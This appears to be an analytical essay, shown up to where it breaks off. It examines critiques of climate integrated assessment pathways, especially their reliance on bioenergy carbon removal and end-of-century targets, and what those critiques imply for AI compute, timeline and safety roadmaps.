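# What critiques of climate pathway modelling imply for quantitative AI governance roadmaps

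## Climate pathway models and AI roadmaps: what they are and how they are built

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links the economy, energy, land use and climate to study climate policy. Researchers have built detailed IAMs since the early 1980s. Governments use them to estimate how fast emissions would have to fall to keep global warming below a given limit, which technologies would have to grow, and how much this would cost. An IAM usually produces a pathway, which is a year-by-year course of emissions, technologies and costs under stated assumptions.

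Climate pathways have been heavily criticized on the grounds that many depend on contested assumptions, above all large future removals of carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air and high discount rates, and that policymakers rarely saw how much the results depended on them. AI roadmaps, which are plans for governing artificial intelligence, now also rely on figures such as the projected computing power behind future systems, forecast dates for new abilities, or dated safety goals. The same problem could arise with them. But climate pathways and AI roadmaps are built differently, which affects which criticisms of pathways also apply to roadmaps.

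### Two kinds of climate model

The modellers' association, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), divides the models into cost-benefit and process-based types in *What are IAMs*.

A cost-benefit IAM puts the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it into one calculation and searches for the best balance between them. The amount of warming comes out at the end, as a result. The best-known example is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model of the economist William Nordhaus. Its equation for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry in period *t* is short:

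E(t) = σ(t) · Y(t) · (1 − μ(t))

Y is world economic output, σ is the CO2 emitted per dollar of output without climate policy, and μ is the share of emissions that policy removes. Raising μ costs money now, but leaving it low causes warming, which reduces output later. The solver searches for the series of μ values that gives the highest total welfare over several centuries.

Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, ran DICE with an updated climate component. On the standard economic settings, the "optimal" pathway reached 2.9 °C of warming in 2100 and net zero CO2 only in 2129. Lowering the discount rate (the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the weight of future costs and benefits) and assuming a different course for the other greenhouse gases brought the optimum down to 1.4 °C. Smith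 and colleagues chose the second group of settings to land near the Paris Agreement's limits, and they warn that the values do not necessarily make economic sense. Still, the results show that "optimal" warming in such a model depends heavily on the modeller's inputs. Governments use cost-benefit models mainly to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage caused by one more tonne of CO2.

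A process-based IAM takes the target as given and computes the cheapest way to meet it. It is far more detailed, with power plants, vehicles, steelworks and farmland in many world regions. It usually leaves out the damage that warming does to the economy, a gap that the researcher Céline Guivarch described as one of the field's big frontiers in a *Q&A* (2018) by the climate news site Carbon Brief. A model without damages cannot show whether 1.5 °C or 2 °C is the better limit, only what it would cost to meet each one. The pathways at the centre of the critiques come from process-based models.

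### A target-driven run, step by step

The run begins with a temperature limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to emissions, so a limit also needs a probability. An 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C is a stricter target than a 50% chance.

Next, the modeller converts the limit into a carbon budget, the total CO2 that the world can still emit while keeping warming below a given level with a given probability. This works because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the CO2 ever emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) gives the arithmetic for 1.5 °C. Warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and other gases and particles will probably add 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C for CO2. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes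 of CO2, this allows around 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. The calculation then subtracts around 220 billion tonnes, nearly all of it CO2 emitted since then. The published central figure is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, a little over three years of emissions at the 2025 rate.

| Warming limit | 17% chance of staying below | 50% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
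| 1.5 °C | 340 | 130 | 30 |
| 1.7 °C | 930 | 500 | 300 |
| 2.0 °C | 1,800 | 1,050 | 690 |

*Remaining carbon budget from the start of 2026, in billion tonnes of CO2, from Forster and colleagues.*

The carbon budget depends partly on choices and estimates. Requiring an 83% chance of staying within 1.5 °C, instead of a 50% chance, shrinks the budget by more than three quarters. Depending on how much other emissions, such as methane, are cut, the budget can rise or fall by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the central estimate itself. Forster and colleagues take their assumptions about those other emissions from an archive of IAM scenarios that reach net zero CO2, so the budget used to constrain the models rests partly on earlier output from the same family of models. Estimates also differ. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put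 the remaining 1.5 °C budget at 150 billion tonnes, higher than the earlier figure even though the world had emitted some 43 billion tonnes in the meantime.

Once the budget is set, the modeller makes assumptions about the society that must stay within it, starting with population and economic growth, because larger and richer populations demand more energy and food. Modellers commonly take both from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how societies might develop without climate policy. The modeller then adds the costs of technologies, the size of fuel reserves, and limits on how fast new equipment can spread. The SSPs describe many of these only in words, such as "low" or "high" cost, and each team chooses its own numbers. These choices affect the results considerably. In the runs that Carbon Brief compared, the German model REMIND reached net zero in 2050 in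 SSP5, while the models MESSAGE and IMAGE did not reach it until the mid-2050s in SSP1, a storyline built around sustainability.

Now the solver can do its work. Gong, Minooei Fard and Tahri (2025), in *Improving accuracy, complexity and policy relevance*, describe the core of these models as constrained optimisation. Stripped down to one line, the problem is:

minimise Σ C(t) / (1 + r)^t, subject to Σ E(t) ≤ B

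C(t) is the cost of the energy and land system in year *t*, r is the discount rate, E(t) is net CO2 emissions and B is the carbon budget. Further constraints require the system to meet demand for energy services (warm rooms, tonnes of steel, kilometres travelled) using each region's resources and existing plant. A run often starts with a trial price on CO2. The price makes fossil fuels more expensive, so investment shifts to cleaner equipment, which gets cheaper as more of it comes into use, and consumers cut back on what has become expensive. If total emissions still exceed the budget, the price goes up and the calculation repeats.

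Two features of the formula matter for the later criticism. First, many models solve all the years at once, so investment decisions in 2030 reflect carbon prices in 2070. Gong and colleagues call this perfect foresight, which no real investor has. Second, the constraint applies to total *net* emissions, usually over the whole century. Cumulative emissions can therefore exceed the budget for some decades if later removals bring the total back down. One way to remove CO2 is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the CO2.

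The resulting pathway lists emissions, energy use, investment and prices, typically in steps of five or ten years, and modellers use a small climate model to check the temperature it leads to. Modellers insist that pathways are not forecasts, and Detlef van Vuuren, who works on IMAGE, told Carbon Brief that they are not blueprints either. He also pointed out that people often wrongly conclude that the 1.5 °C target is out of reach without carbon capture if most pathways that meet it use the technology. To support that conclusion, modellers would have to run the model without carbon capture, and even if that run failed, the result would apply only to the model.

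### From modelling teams to governments

About thirty IAMs supplied pathways to the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. But Gong and colleagues find that IPCC scenarios mostly rely on five or six global models. MESSAGE comes from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, REMIND from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, IMAGE from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, and GCAM from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Several Asian institutes developed AIM, and several Italian institutes developed WITCH.

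The IPCC does no modelling of its own. It organised and published its own emissions scenarios until 2006, then handed the job to researchers, who founded the IAMC in 2007 to coordinate it. But the researchers and the IPCC still overlap. According to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, most leaders of IAM groups have served as IPCC authors, and some have worked on its scenarios since the 1990s.

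Today modelling teams send their results to a shared database. *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra et al., 2022) counts 2,266 scenarios from a 22-month open call for the sixth IPCC report, and the organisers vetted all those with global data. The full archive at IIASA, which includes national and sectoral scenarios, holds 3,131. IPCC authors sort and summarise the material, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Collection for the seventh report is under way. Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* set 29 September 2026 as the cut-off for the first draft, and later entries are due to go into the second draft in 2027. Submission is voluntary, and the call comes from a group of scientists, with no formal standing at the IPCC.

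Pathways also reach governments directly. Gong and colleagues trace their influence on the European Union's emissions trading system and 2040 climate target, and on China's pledge of net zero by 2060. A network of 127 central banks and financial supervisors uses them to test how banks would fare under climate policy. Opinions differ on whether this influence is healthy. *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 conference session at which Rachel Warren defended IAMs as essential when modellers use them openly, while Gaurav Gharde argued that their economics favours delaying action. Participants also heard about Vienna, where planners revised model-led pathways for home heating after surveys showed that residents opposed them.

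### The three parts of an AI roadmap

An AI roadmap has no single model at its core. It usually draws on up to three kinds of material, often from different organisations.

A compute trajectory projects how much computing power AI developers will use. The common measure is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If the compute used in the largest training run quadruples every year, it will grow a hundredfold in a little over three years, compared with between six and seven years if it doubles annually. This matters to regulators because some rules apply above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. With faster growth, more models will cross that threshold sooner.

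Capability timelines estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound nearly alike to a lay reader. Rewording the same milestone can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on compute trends gave central estimates in the 2030s. Some timelines are written as stories, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario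 that follows the technology's progress step by step.

Safety roadmaps set out which safeguards, research results or security measures a developer or government intends to have, and by when. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's own safety work. Some plans use a trigger instead of a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI systems can complete several-week software projects unaided or have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

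### Forward from trends, back from targets

Most of the AI material works forward from present evidence to a future date. This is true of expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, the main forecasting methods in the RAND review. A target-driven climate model run starts from an end point that governments have agreed on and works backward to the steps that would lead there.

Climate modellers also run their models forward to estimate where current policies lead, and the older IPCC scenarios were mostly of this kind. Those of 1992 and 2000 included no climate policy; they supplied emissions so that climate scientists could calculate the warming. Kate Dooley and colleagues, quoted by Carbon Brief, regard the later move to target-driven scenarios as a critical change that gave IAMs considerable authority over policy. On this reading, AI forecasting today has more in common with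 the climate scenarios of the 1990s than with the pathways that critics attack.

A doubtful assumption affects backward and forward runs differently. A backward run fixes the end point and adjusts the route to reach it. If a modeller assumes that a cheap way of removing CO2 will be available in 2070, the solver can allow more emissions in 2030 and still meet the target, so optimism about a distant technology reduces the cuts required now. In a forward run, a doubtful assumption shifts the projected date. An overly high growth rate puts a capability's arrival too early and an overly low one puts it too late, but readers can at least compare the date with events as they happen.

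Safety roadmaps most closely resemble climate pathways because they contain goals and deadlines. But a developer typically sets those goals itself. No solver connects them to projected compute or to an accepted level of risk, and the method provides no way to tell whether the goals together would be enough.

A carbon budget is possible because scientists can count tonnes of CO2 and have measured how warming responds to cumulative emissions, and because governments have agreed on a limit. Analysts of AI can count FLOP, but nobody has established how much harm follows from a given amount of training compute, and there is no agreed limit on harm from which to work back. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. A compute threshold resembles a carbon budget in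 being a number with a legal duty attached, but it applies to the size of a single training run and doesn't indicate how many such runs the world can safely have.

AI forecasts could become somewhat more like climate pathways even without an equivalent of the carbon budget. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how a timeline would change if investment or diplomacy were different. These would link forecasts to decisions, as climate pathways do.

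### Three questions for every assumption

A modelling assumption is a problem for policy when experts disagree about it, changing it would change the model's results, and the policymakers who act on those results have no practical way to notice it. Merely listing a model's simplifications proves little against it, because every model simplifies.

The assumption about world population strongly affects energy demand, but it isn't troubling in this sense because anyone can look it up in scenario databases. Assumptions about the falling cost of renewable energy are harder to trace. Carbon Brief found in 2018 that REMIND made solar and wind cheaper as their use grew, while most other IAMs did not. As a result, three models used more renewable energy in 2100 with no climate policy than two others used while limiting warming to 2 °C. Experts also generally expected much more from solar power than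 the models did. A reader who looked only at the finished graphs would have seen different energy mixes but could not have told which equation had produced them.

Critics often call such assumptions hidden, but IAM teams reject the word. As early as 1997, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked in the title of a paper whether these models were a transparent tool or an "opaque screen hiding value-laden assumptions". When Rosen criticized a large multi-model study in a 2015 review, the study's team replied in *A short note on integrated assessment modeling approaches* that the review was full of misconceptions about their methods.

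The most useful evidence on the dispute comes from Skea, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Their concessions carry some weight because Skea and Shukla were then co-chairs of the IPCC group that relies on IAMs, and the paper largely defends the field. They report that teams generally document the structure and basic equations of their models well, on public websites. Documentation of input assumptions is "patchy", partly because a single IAM has too many of them for a journal article. Some teams publish their full code, but running it takes expert skill. Skea and colleagues also accept that users of the models have heard too little about discount rates and about the practice of aiming for a temperature in 2100, which usually lets warming exceed the target around mid-century. The IPCC's responses include *Annex III* to its sixth report, which covers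 scenarios and modelling methods.

So most of the assumptions that critics describe are available to some readers but not others, and neither "hidden" nor "published" describes them well. It is more accurate to ask, as Skea and colleagues do, for whom a model is transparent. Another modeller can find a discount rate in a technical manual, but a minister who reads a summary cannot. *Scenarios* observes that assumptions are often left out when others use a scenario, even where the original paper stated them clearly. The third part of the test therefore concerns which assumptions reach the decision-maker.

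Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting lacks independent validation of its influential models, and they call for adversarial scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling. But much of the scrutiny in climate modelling came late, which makes it an awkward standard to borrow. Skea and colleagues date the growth in published critiques to the years after the fifth IPCC report of 2014, by which time a 2 °C pathway from climate pathway models was already a favourite in the negotiations.

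## Negative emissions in climate pathways

Negative emissions are CO2 that people take out of the air and store. Most of the 2 °C pathways that the IPCC assessed in 2014 depend on them, mainly through bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Critics make three separate claims: that the removal may never happen, that counting on it delays emissions cuts, and that people who used the pathways did not know the pathways assumed it. These claims often appear together, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

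### From Swedish paper mills to the IPCC

The idea of BECCS came partly out of the Swedish paper industry. In 2000, according to Carbon Brief's *Timeline*, a history based on interviews with the people involved, a doctoral student in Stockholm named Kenneth Möllersten was working out what paper mills could gain by capturing their CO2 and burying it. Because the carbon in the wood had come from the air, burying it would leave less CO2 in the air than before. Michael Obersteiner, a researcher at IIASA, heard Möllersten speak in Cambridge in April 2001. Obersteiner was annoyed that 450 parts per million of CO2 had become the accepted climate target simply because IAMs could not project anything lower. Möllersten's process might make a lower level possible, and he and Obersteiner wrote a paper in two weeks.

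David Keith and James Rhodes were working on the same combination at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2001, Keith estimated that it would cost about $90 per tonne of carbon, but he already expected that growing energy crops on a large scale would not bring environmental benefits.

In *Managing Climate Risk*, a one-page article in *Science*, Obersteiner, Azar and colleagues (2001) presented BECCS as a way to manage risk. They argued that nobody can fix a safe concentration of greenhouse gases in advance, so the world needs options in case climate damage turns out far worse than expected. Using the MESSAGE model, they calculated that BECCS could reduce emissions by more than 500 billion tonnes of carbon (about 1,800 billion tonnes of CO2) over the century. In a working paper with the same title, Obersteiner and colleagues warned that a strategy based on predicting the future climate may underestimate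 uncertainty.

Obersteiner later told Carbon Brief that the plan was to aim for an ambitious target without BECCS and keep the technology ready as a backstop. In his view, modellers then "misused" the concept by putting it into ordinary pathways. He and Möllersten repeated the complaint shortly before the COP30 climate conference, in Bloomberg's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* (2025). They said they had intended removal to cancel past emissions, but governments now treat it as a substitute for difficult cuts. According to Obersteiner, the group had emphasized that future removal "should never be used as an excuse to delay emission reductions". The *Science* article contains no such warning, and concludes that increasing use of bioenergy with carbon removal will be "instrumental" in limiting risk. The two may well have given the warning elsewhere, but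 a modeller who read only the article would have found little against using BECCS in an ordinary pathway.

Modelling teams began to include BECCS around 2005. Detlef van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the lowest pathways at the time levelled off at 450 parts per million of CO2, and that under new estimates of the climate's sensitivity, these had at best an even chance of staying below 2 °C. Teams wanted lower pathways, and BECCS made them possible in the models.

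In 2007 an IPCC expert meeting in Noordwijkerhout, the Netherlands, selected a low pathway for climate scientists to study. The two lowest candidates that covered several greenhouse gases both came from van Vuuren's IMAGE team. Modellers label such pathways by radiative forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause, in watts per square metre. One candidate reached 2.9 without negative emissions. The meeting chose the other, which reached 2.6 with them. Most other teams then worked out how to reach 2.6 in their own models, and the large majority of the resulting pathways included negative emissions. The meeting's choice thus did much to bring negative emissions into the next generation of pathways.

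By the time of the fifth IPCC report in 2014, modellers had produced 116 pathways with a good chance of staying below 2 °C, and 104 of them used BECCS. Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, counted 101 with net-negative emissions in the second half of the century, meaning the world removes more CO2 than it emits.

### Why the cheapest solution contains so much removal

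Net emissions are gross emissions minus removals, so the budget constraint in a target-driven run can be written as:

Σ G(t) − Σ R(t) ≤ B

A carbon budget limits cumulative net CO2 emissions, which are emissions minus removals. Removing a tonne in 2080 therefore counts the same as not emitting one in 2030. Fuss and colleagues put the budget for a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C at no more than 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015. Some pathways included the removal of 1,000 billion tonnes over the century through bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which raised the permitted gross emissions to about 2,200 billion tonnes.

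The solver adds removal until another tonne would cost more than the most expensive emissions cut still needed. Some cuts are very expensive, for example in long-distance transport, agriculture and certain industrial processes, so a large supply of cheap removal lowers the cost of the whole pathway. *Biophysical and economic limits to negative CO2 emissions* (Smith, Davis and colleagues) drew on six IAMs, which priced BECCS in 2100 at an average of $132 per tonne of carbon, or $36 per tonne of CO2. Current estimates for removal methods in general vary widely. The third edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) gives a range from less than $10 to over $1,000 per tonne of CO2, and for most methods the upper estimate exceeds $200. Modellers also discount later costs, which makes removal late in the century look cheaper still.

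BECCS had further advantages in the models. It supplies energy as well as removing carbon, whereas direct air capture, which uses machines to remove CO2 from the air, consumes a lot of energy. The models also included few alternatives. Of the 540 pathways in the first edition of Edwards and colleagues' assessment, 96% included BECCS, but only 27% included direct air capture and 1% enhanced weathering (spreading crushed rock that absorbs CO2). Chatham House (2020), in a paper warning against overreliance on BECCS, noted that it is easier to model than many other removal methods, even though it remained unproven at scale.

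The solver also treats future removal as certain. Obersteiner objects that IAMs rule out thinking about risk because they are deterministic, meaning that each run has a single outcome. A cautious planner who thought BECCS had a one-in-three chance of failing would keep part of the carbon budget in reserve. In a run with perfect foresight and a guaranteed supply of removal in 2070, a reserve only adds cost, so the cheapest pathway has none.

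The solver can trade emissions cuts now for removals later at a known rate only because it has a carbon budget, and AI roadmaps have no equivalent. If a roadmap puts off safety work because a later solution seems likely, the delay is a human judgement, and no equation requires the planner to state how much later work must make up for it.

### A target for 2100 and a limit on the peak

Much of the net-negative total in climate pathways comes from how modellers write the temperature limit into the model, not from the limit itself. They commonly set a level of forcing or cumulative emissions for 2100 and leave the preceding decades unconstrained. The cheapest solution is then often an overshoot, in which warming exceeds the limit for a time and later CO2 removal brings it back down. Because warming follows cumulative CO2, it should roughly stop when net CO2 emissions reach zero. Going below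 zero is necessary only to lower the temperature again or to compensate for other gases.

Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, measured the effect by running an energy model called GET-Climate in two ways. They first set a forcing target for 2100 and recorded the temperature the model reached in that year. They then ran the model with that temperature as a ceiling for the entire century. They repeated the pair of runs for three levels of stringency and with a version of DICE that excluded damage from warming.

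| GET-Climate, 2020–2100 | Target for 2100 only | 1.6 °C ceiling all century |
|---|---|---|
| Gross CO2 emissions | 1,430 | 1,430 |
| Gross removals | 1,010 | 980 |
| Net emissions over the period | 420 | 450 |
| Net-negative emissions | 400 | 170 |
| Cost, share of discounted world output | 1.54% | 1.64% |

*Results for the strictest pair of targets, from Johansson and colleagues. Emissions and removals are in billion tonnes of CO2.*

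The ceiling cut net-negative emissions by more than half. The rest offset methane and nitrous oxide emissions, which were more expensive to reduce. When Johansson and colleagues fixed those gases at a lower level, net-negative CO2 almost disappeared. In DICE, the ceiling alone left very little. Avoiding the overshoot added little to the cost in GET-Climate but more in DICE, where the cost rose from 2.11% to 2.83%. Neither model included the damage that a lower peak would prevent.

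Discounting explains most of the gap between the two kinds of run. The gap is also wider because the forcing from a tonne of CO2 fades over time. Removing 0.4 tonnes in 2100 cancels the forcing from a tonne emitted today, but cancelling its effect on temperature takes about a full tonne. A forcing target therefore makes late removal look more effective than it is.

However, the ceiling barely changed gross removal through BECCS. It made emissions fall faster in the early decades and left them higher in the second half of the century. The end-of-century target thus explains the overshoot and the slower early cuts, but not the reliance on removal. A pathway with no overshoot can still depend on almost a trillion tonnes of removal. The result for gross removal comes from one model, since DICE calculates only net emissions. With 50% more biomass available, the two types of target did produce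 somewhat different amounts late in the century.

### Whether the removal will arrive

Fuss and colleagues report that BECCS removes between 2 and 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2050 in the 2 °C pathways of the fifth IPCC report. Smith, Davis and colleagues put the median for 2100 at 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 12 billion tonnes of CO2. A 2018 review led by Fuss gives a median of 15 billion tonnes in 2100 for later pathways that aim at 1.5 °C.

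Smith, Davis and colleagues estimate that energy crops need 0.1 to 0.4 hectares for every tonne of carbon removed per year. Removing 3.3 billion tonnes a year would therefore take between 330 million and 1.3 billion hectares. The lower figure is about the area of India, and the upper one is about a third more than the area of the United States.

Edwards and colleagues report that BECCS actually removed 0.51 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, all of it at three plants in the United States. This was less than the 0.61 million tonnes removed in 2023. The largest plant, in Illinois, stopped injecting CO2 in October 2024 after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir, and did not resume until September 2025.

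| BECCS | Million tonnes of CO2 per year |
|---|---|
| 2 °C pathways, in 2050 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2 °C pathways, in 2100 (median) | about 12,000 |
| 1.5 °C pathways, in 2100 (median and range) | 15,000 (3,000–31,000) |
| Expected by 2030 from plants under construction | 4.8 |
| Removed in 2025 | 0.51 |

*Pathway figures from Fuss and colleagues, Smith, Davis and colleagues, and Fuss (2018); the last two rows from Edwards and colleagues.*

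To remove even 2 billion tonnes a year by 2050, BECCS would have to grow by about 39% a year for 25 years. All the newer removal methods together, including BECCS, grew almost that fast between 2020 and 2025, at around 36% a year, though mostly because of biochar, a charcoal that farmers add to soil. But they still remove only 2 million tonnes a year. People now remove 2.2 billion tonnes a year in total, about 5% of gross emissions, and forests account for nearly all of it.

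Short-term projections have a poor record. The first edition of the same assessment used company announcements to project that the newer methods would remove over 11 million tonnes in 2025, more than five times what they did remove. A major reason was an American project to collect CO2 from 30 ethanol plants, whose pipeline was suspended until 2028 because of local opposition. Across the field, Edwards and colleagues find that companies have built only 20% of planned capacity in recent years.

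These figures also count gross removal. IAMs generally treated bioenergy as carbon-neutral, on the assumption that new plants absorb as much CO2 as the fuel releases. For ethanol plants with carbon capture, net removal is only 2–13% below the gross figure if the calculation starts at the capture equipment. But one analysis of the whole supply chain, cited by Edwards and colleagues, found that a plant emitted 1.68 tonnes for every tonne it captured. Wood may be worse. *Decades of increased emissions from forest fuelled BECCS* (2026) models several sources of wood and finds that BECCS plants burning it are unlikely to produce negative emissions within 150 years, because most of the emissions occur before the wood reaches the power station. No BECCS plant currently burns wood, but developers plan at least 16 that would.

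In *Expert assessment concludes negative emissions scenarios may not deliver* (2016), Naomi Vaughan and Clair Gough assessed the assumptions behind BECCS through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements where data are lacking. The specialists they consulted thought the technical assumptions about carbon capture and storage were realistic, but that the assumptions about the amount of bioenergy, public support and governance were unrealistic. A single elicitation is weak evidence about the 2070s, but the stalled pipeline fits its findings. The trouble in Illinois, however, was technical, and technical problems worried the specialists less.

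A simple example gives the size of the risk. Suppose that a plan assumes 10 billion tonnes of removal a year for 30 years:

- planned removal: 10 × 30 = 300 billion tonnes
- actual removal, if a third of it arrives: 100 billion tonnes
- CO2 left in the air: 200 billion tonnes
- extra warming at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes: 0.09 °C

A shortfall of 200 billion tonnes is more than the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of 1.5 °C, which Forster and colleagues put at 130 billion tonnes. Guarding against it in advance would take extra cuts of 8 billion tonnes a year, nearly a fifth of today's gross annual emissions, for 25 years. Those 25 years would be over by the time the shortfall became obvious. In a pathway with 1,000 billion tonnes of removal, the same failure rate would add 0.3 °C of warming.

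Recent work on overshoot adds to these doubts. Eight modelling teams produced new pathways for Edwards and colleagues. In the most ambitious, warming passes 1.5 °C in the early 2030s and peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around 2050. Returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 depends heavily on removing CO2. The teams aimed for a 50% chance of doing so, and the world will need even more removal if the climate responds more strongly than expected. Scientists are also unsure whether removing a tonne of CO2 cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues concluded in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) that nobody can be confident of bringing temperatures down on the timescales policymakers now expect.

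Storage space may be another limit. In *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (2025), Matthew Gidden and colleagues excluded rock formations where injecting CO2 would be risky and estimated that the remaining formations could hold about 1,460 billion tonnes worldwide. Johansson and colleagues had assumed 2,000 billion tonnes in GET-Climate. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, filling all the space in Gidden's estimate with CO2 from the air would lower the temperature by about 0.7 °C. Fossil-fuel plants with carbon capture would compete for the same space.

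There is strong evidence that carbon removal may fall far short of what the pathways assumed, including measured deployment, missed projections and physical limits, as well as expert opinion. This evidence doesn't prove that removal will fail, because a technology can start small and grow for decades, as solar power did. But anyone whose plan depends on removal should treat it as uncertain.

### Whether assuming removal delays cuts

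In October 2016 the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters published *The trouble with negative emissions* in *Science* and called negative-emission technologies an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reprints a critical letter from Lackner and colleagues along with Anderson and Peters's reply.

Lackner and colleagues wrote that Anderson and Peters had given no evidence that faith in negative emissions had held back emissions cuts. They thought free riding, in which each country gains by leaving the effort to others, was enough to explain why countries had not cut more. Carbon removal might suffer less from this problem, they wrote, because it requires money rather than changes in people's behaviour. They argued that the world needed every available option because so little of the carbon budget was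 left. They compared negative emissions to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even though it may not work.

Anderson and Peters replied that they also supported research into removal and possibly its use, but objected to planning on it. They compared relying on removal to letting someone jump into a raging torrent on the promise of a rescue technology that did not yet exist. They argued that governments should cut emissions as though large-scale removal will never come, and could aim for a lower temperature if it does. As evidence of delay, they noted that fossil fuel use is considerably lower in pathways without negative emissions than in those with them. The gap between what governments had pledged and what the Paris Agreement requires would also look much larger, they wrote, if the calculation left removal out.

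The two sides meant different kinds of delay. Anderson and Peters were right about delay in the models, where the effect is clear. Fuss and colleagues also report that pathways without negative emissions cost substantially more. But Lackner and colleagues were asking about governments, and comparing model runs cannot show that any government cut emissions less because it expected removal later. Evidence for that would have to come from actual decisions, such as countries relaxing their near-term targets after adopting removal plans. The reply to the letter contains no such evidence.

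The timing also suggests that other causes mattered more, at least at first. Smith, Davis and colleagues note that greenhouse gas emissions grew faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Modelling teams took up BECCS only around the mid-2000s, and the best-known pathway that uses it dates from 2007, so BECCS can explain little of the earlier failure to cut emissions.

Evidence from more recent government plans is mixed. A Climate Action Tracker analysis cited by Bloomberg found that most countries that had filed plans with net zero goals before COP30 were relying on removal to meet them. None of the roughly 60 countries that had updated their plans since the 2023 agreement to move away from fossil fuels had included a target for cutting oil and gas production. This is consistent with the fear that removal takes the place of cuts, though it does not establish which caused which. Yet even if the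 prospect of removal has encouraged governments to delay cuts, most are not planning to provide it. Governments have promised far less removal than the pathways contain. Edwards and colleagues put the shortfall in 2050 at 5.2 billion tonnes a year compared with the most ambitious pathways, and only about a third of countries mention the newer removal methods in their mid-century strategies.

Delay also leads to more CO2 removal in the models. In the study by Edwards and colleagues, modelling teams compared immediate action with a ten-year delay. The delay raised peak warming by about 0.15 °C, and the delayed pathways removed around 28% more CO2 between reaching net zero and 2100. Each year of high emissions uses up more of the carbon budget, so meeting the same target from a later start requires more removal. Political delay could therefore be a cause of the growing removal in successive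 generations of pathways, rather than a result of it.

This is part of the modellers' own defence. They had to answer questions about very low temperature limits that left little room while emissions were still rising. They also describe their runs, including the new ones for Edwards and colleagues, as exploratory. In 2016, Van Vuuren asked whether decision-makers should accept the risk that carbon removal would never become available, or cut emissions more sharply at once and keep their options open. He called on scientists to help them decide.

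Later studies showed that pathways could rely less on negative emissions than the early ones suggested. Of the 90 pathways consistent with 1.5 °C in the IPCC's 2018 special report, Johansson and colleagues count 11 in which net-negative emissions stay below 5 billion tonnes a year, against a median of 12 billion in 2100 for the whole group. The modellers behind those 11 had limited removal directly, restricted the supply of bioenergy or made it more expensive. Only one pathway had no net-negative emissions. Some removal therefore seems hard to avoid at 1.5 °C, but the very large amounts resulted partly from the options and prices that modellers had put into the models. Any single run can fairly be called "exploratory", but the term is less convincing for a collection in which nearly every run relies on the same solution.

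The modellers and critics also overlap. Christian Azar helped to write the 2001 proposal, led one of the first teams to model BECCS and co-wrote the later study that showed how much the form of the target matters. Peters co-wrote that study and the 2014 commentary by Fuss and colleagues.

Anderson and Peters' advice holds even if the promise of removal has never led governments to delay emissions cuts. If a plan relies on removal and removal fails, people who had no say in the decision bear the consequences. Obersteiner made the same objection in ENN's *Thinking outside the box on climate mitigation*, calling it morally unacceptable to place the burden on future generations.

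### Whether readers knew

The claim that policymakers did not know about the carbon removal has the least evidence. Laurie Laybourn, director of the think tank Strategic Climate Risks Initiative, told Bloomberg that people used modelling results "without knowing the assumptions and caveats". According to Laybourn, the results gave politicians cover to say that 2 °C and then 1.5 °C were still possible. This is one informed person's recollection, and neither Bloomberg nor Carbon Brief cites a survey of what negotiators or ministers understood.

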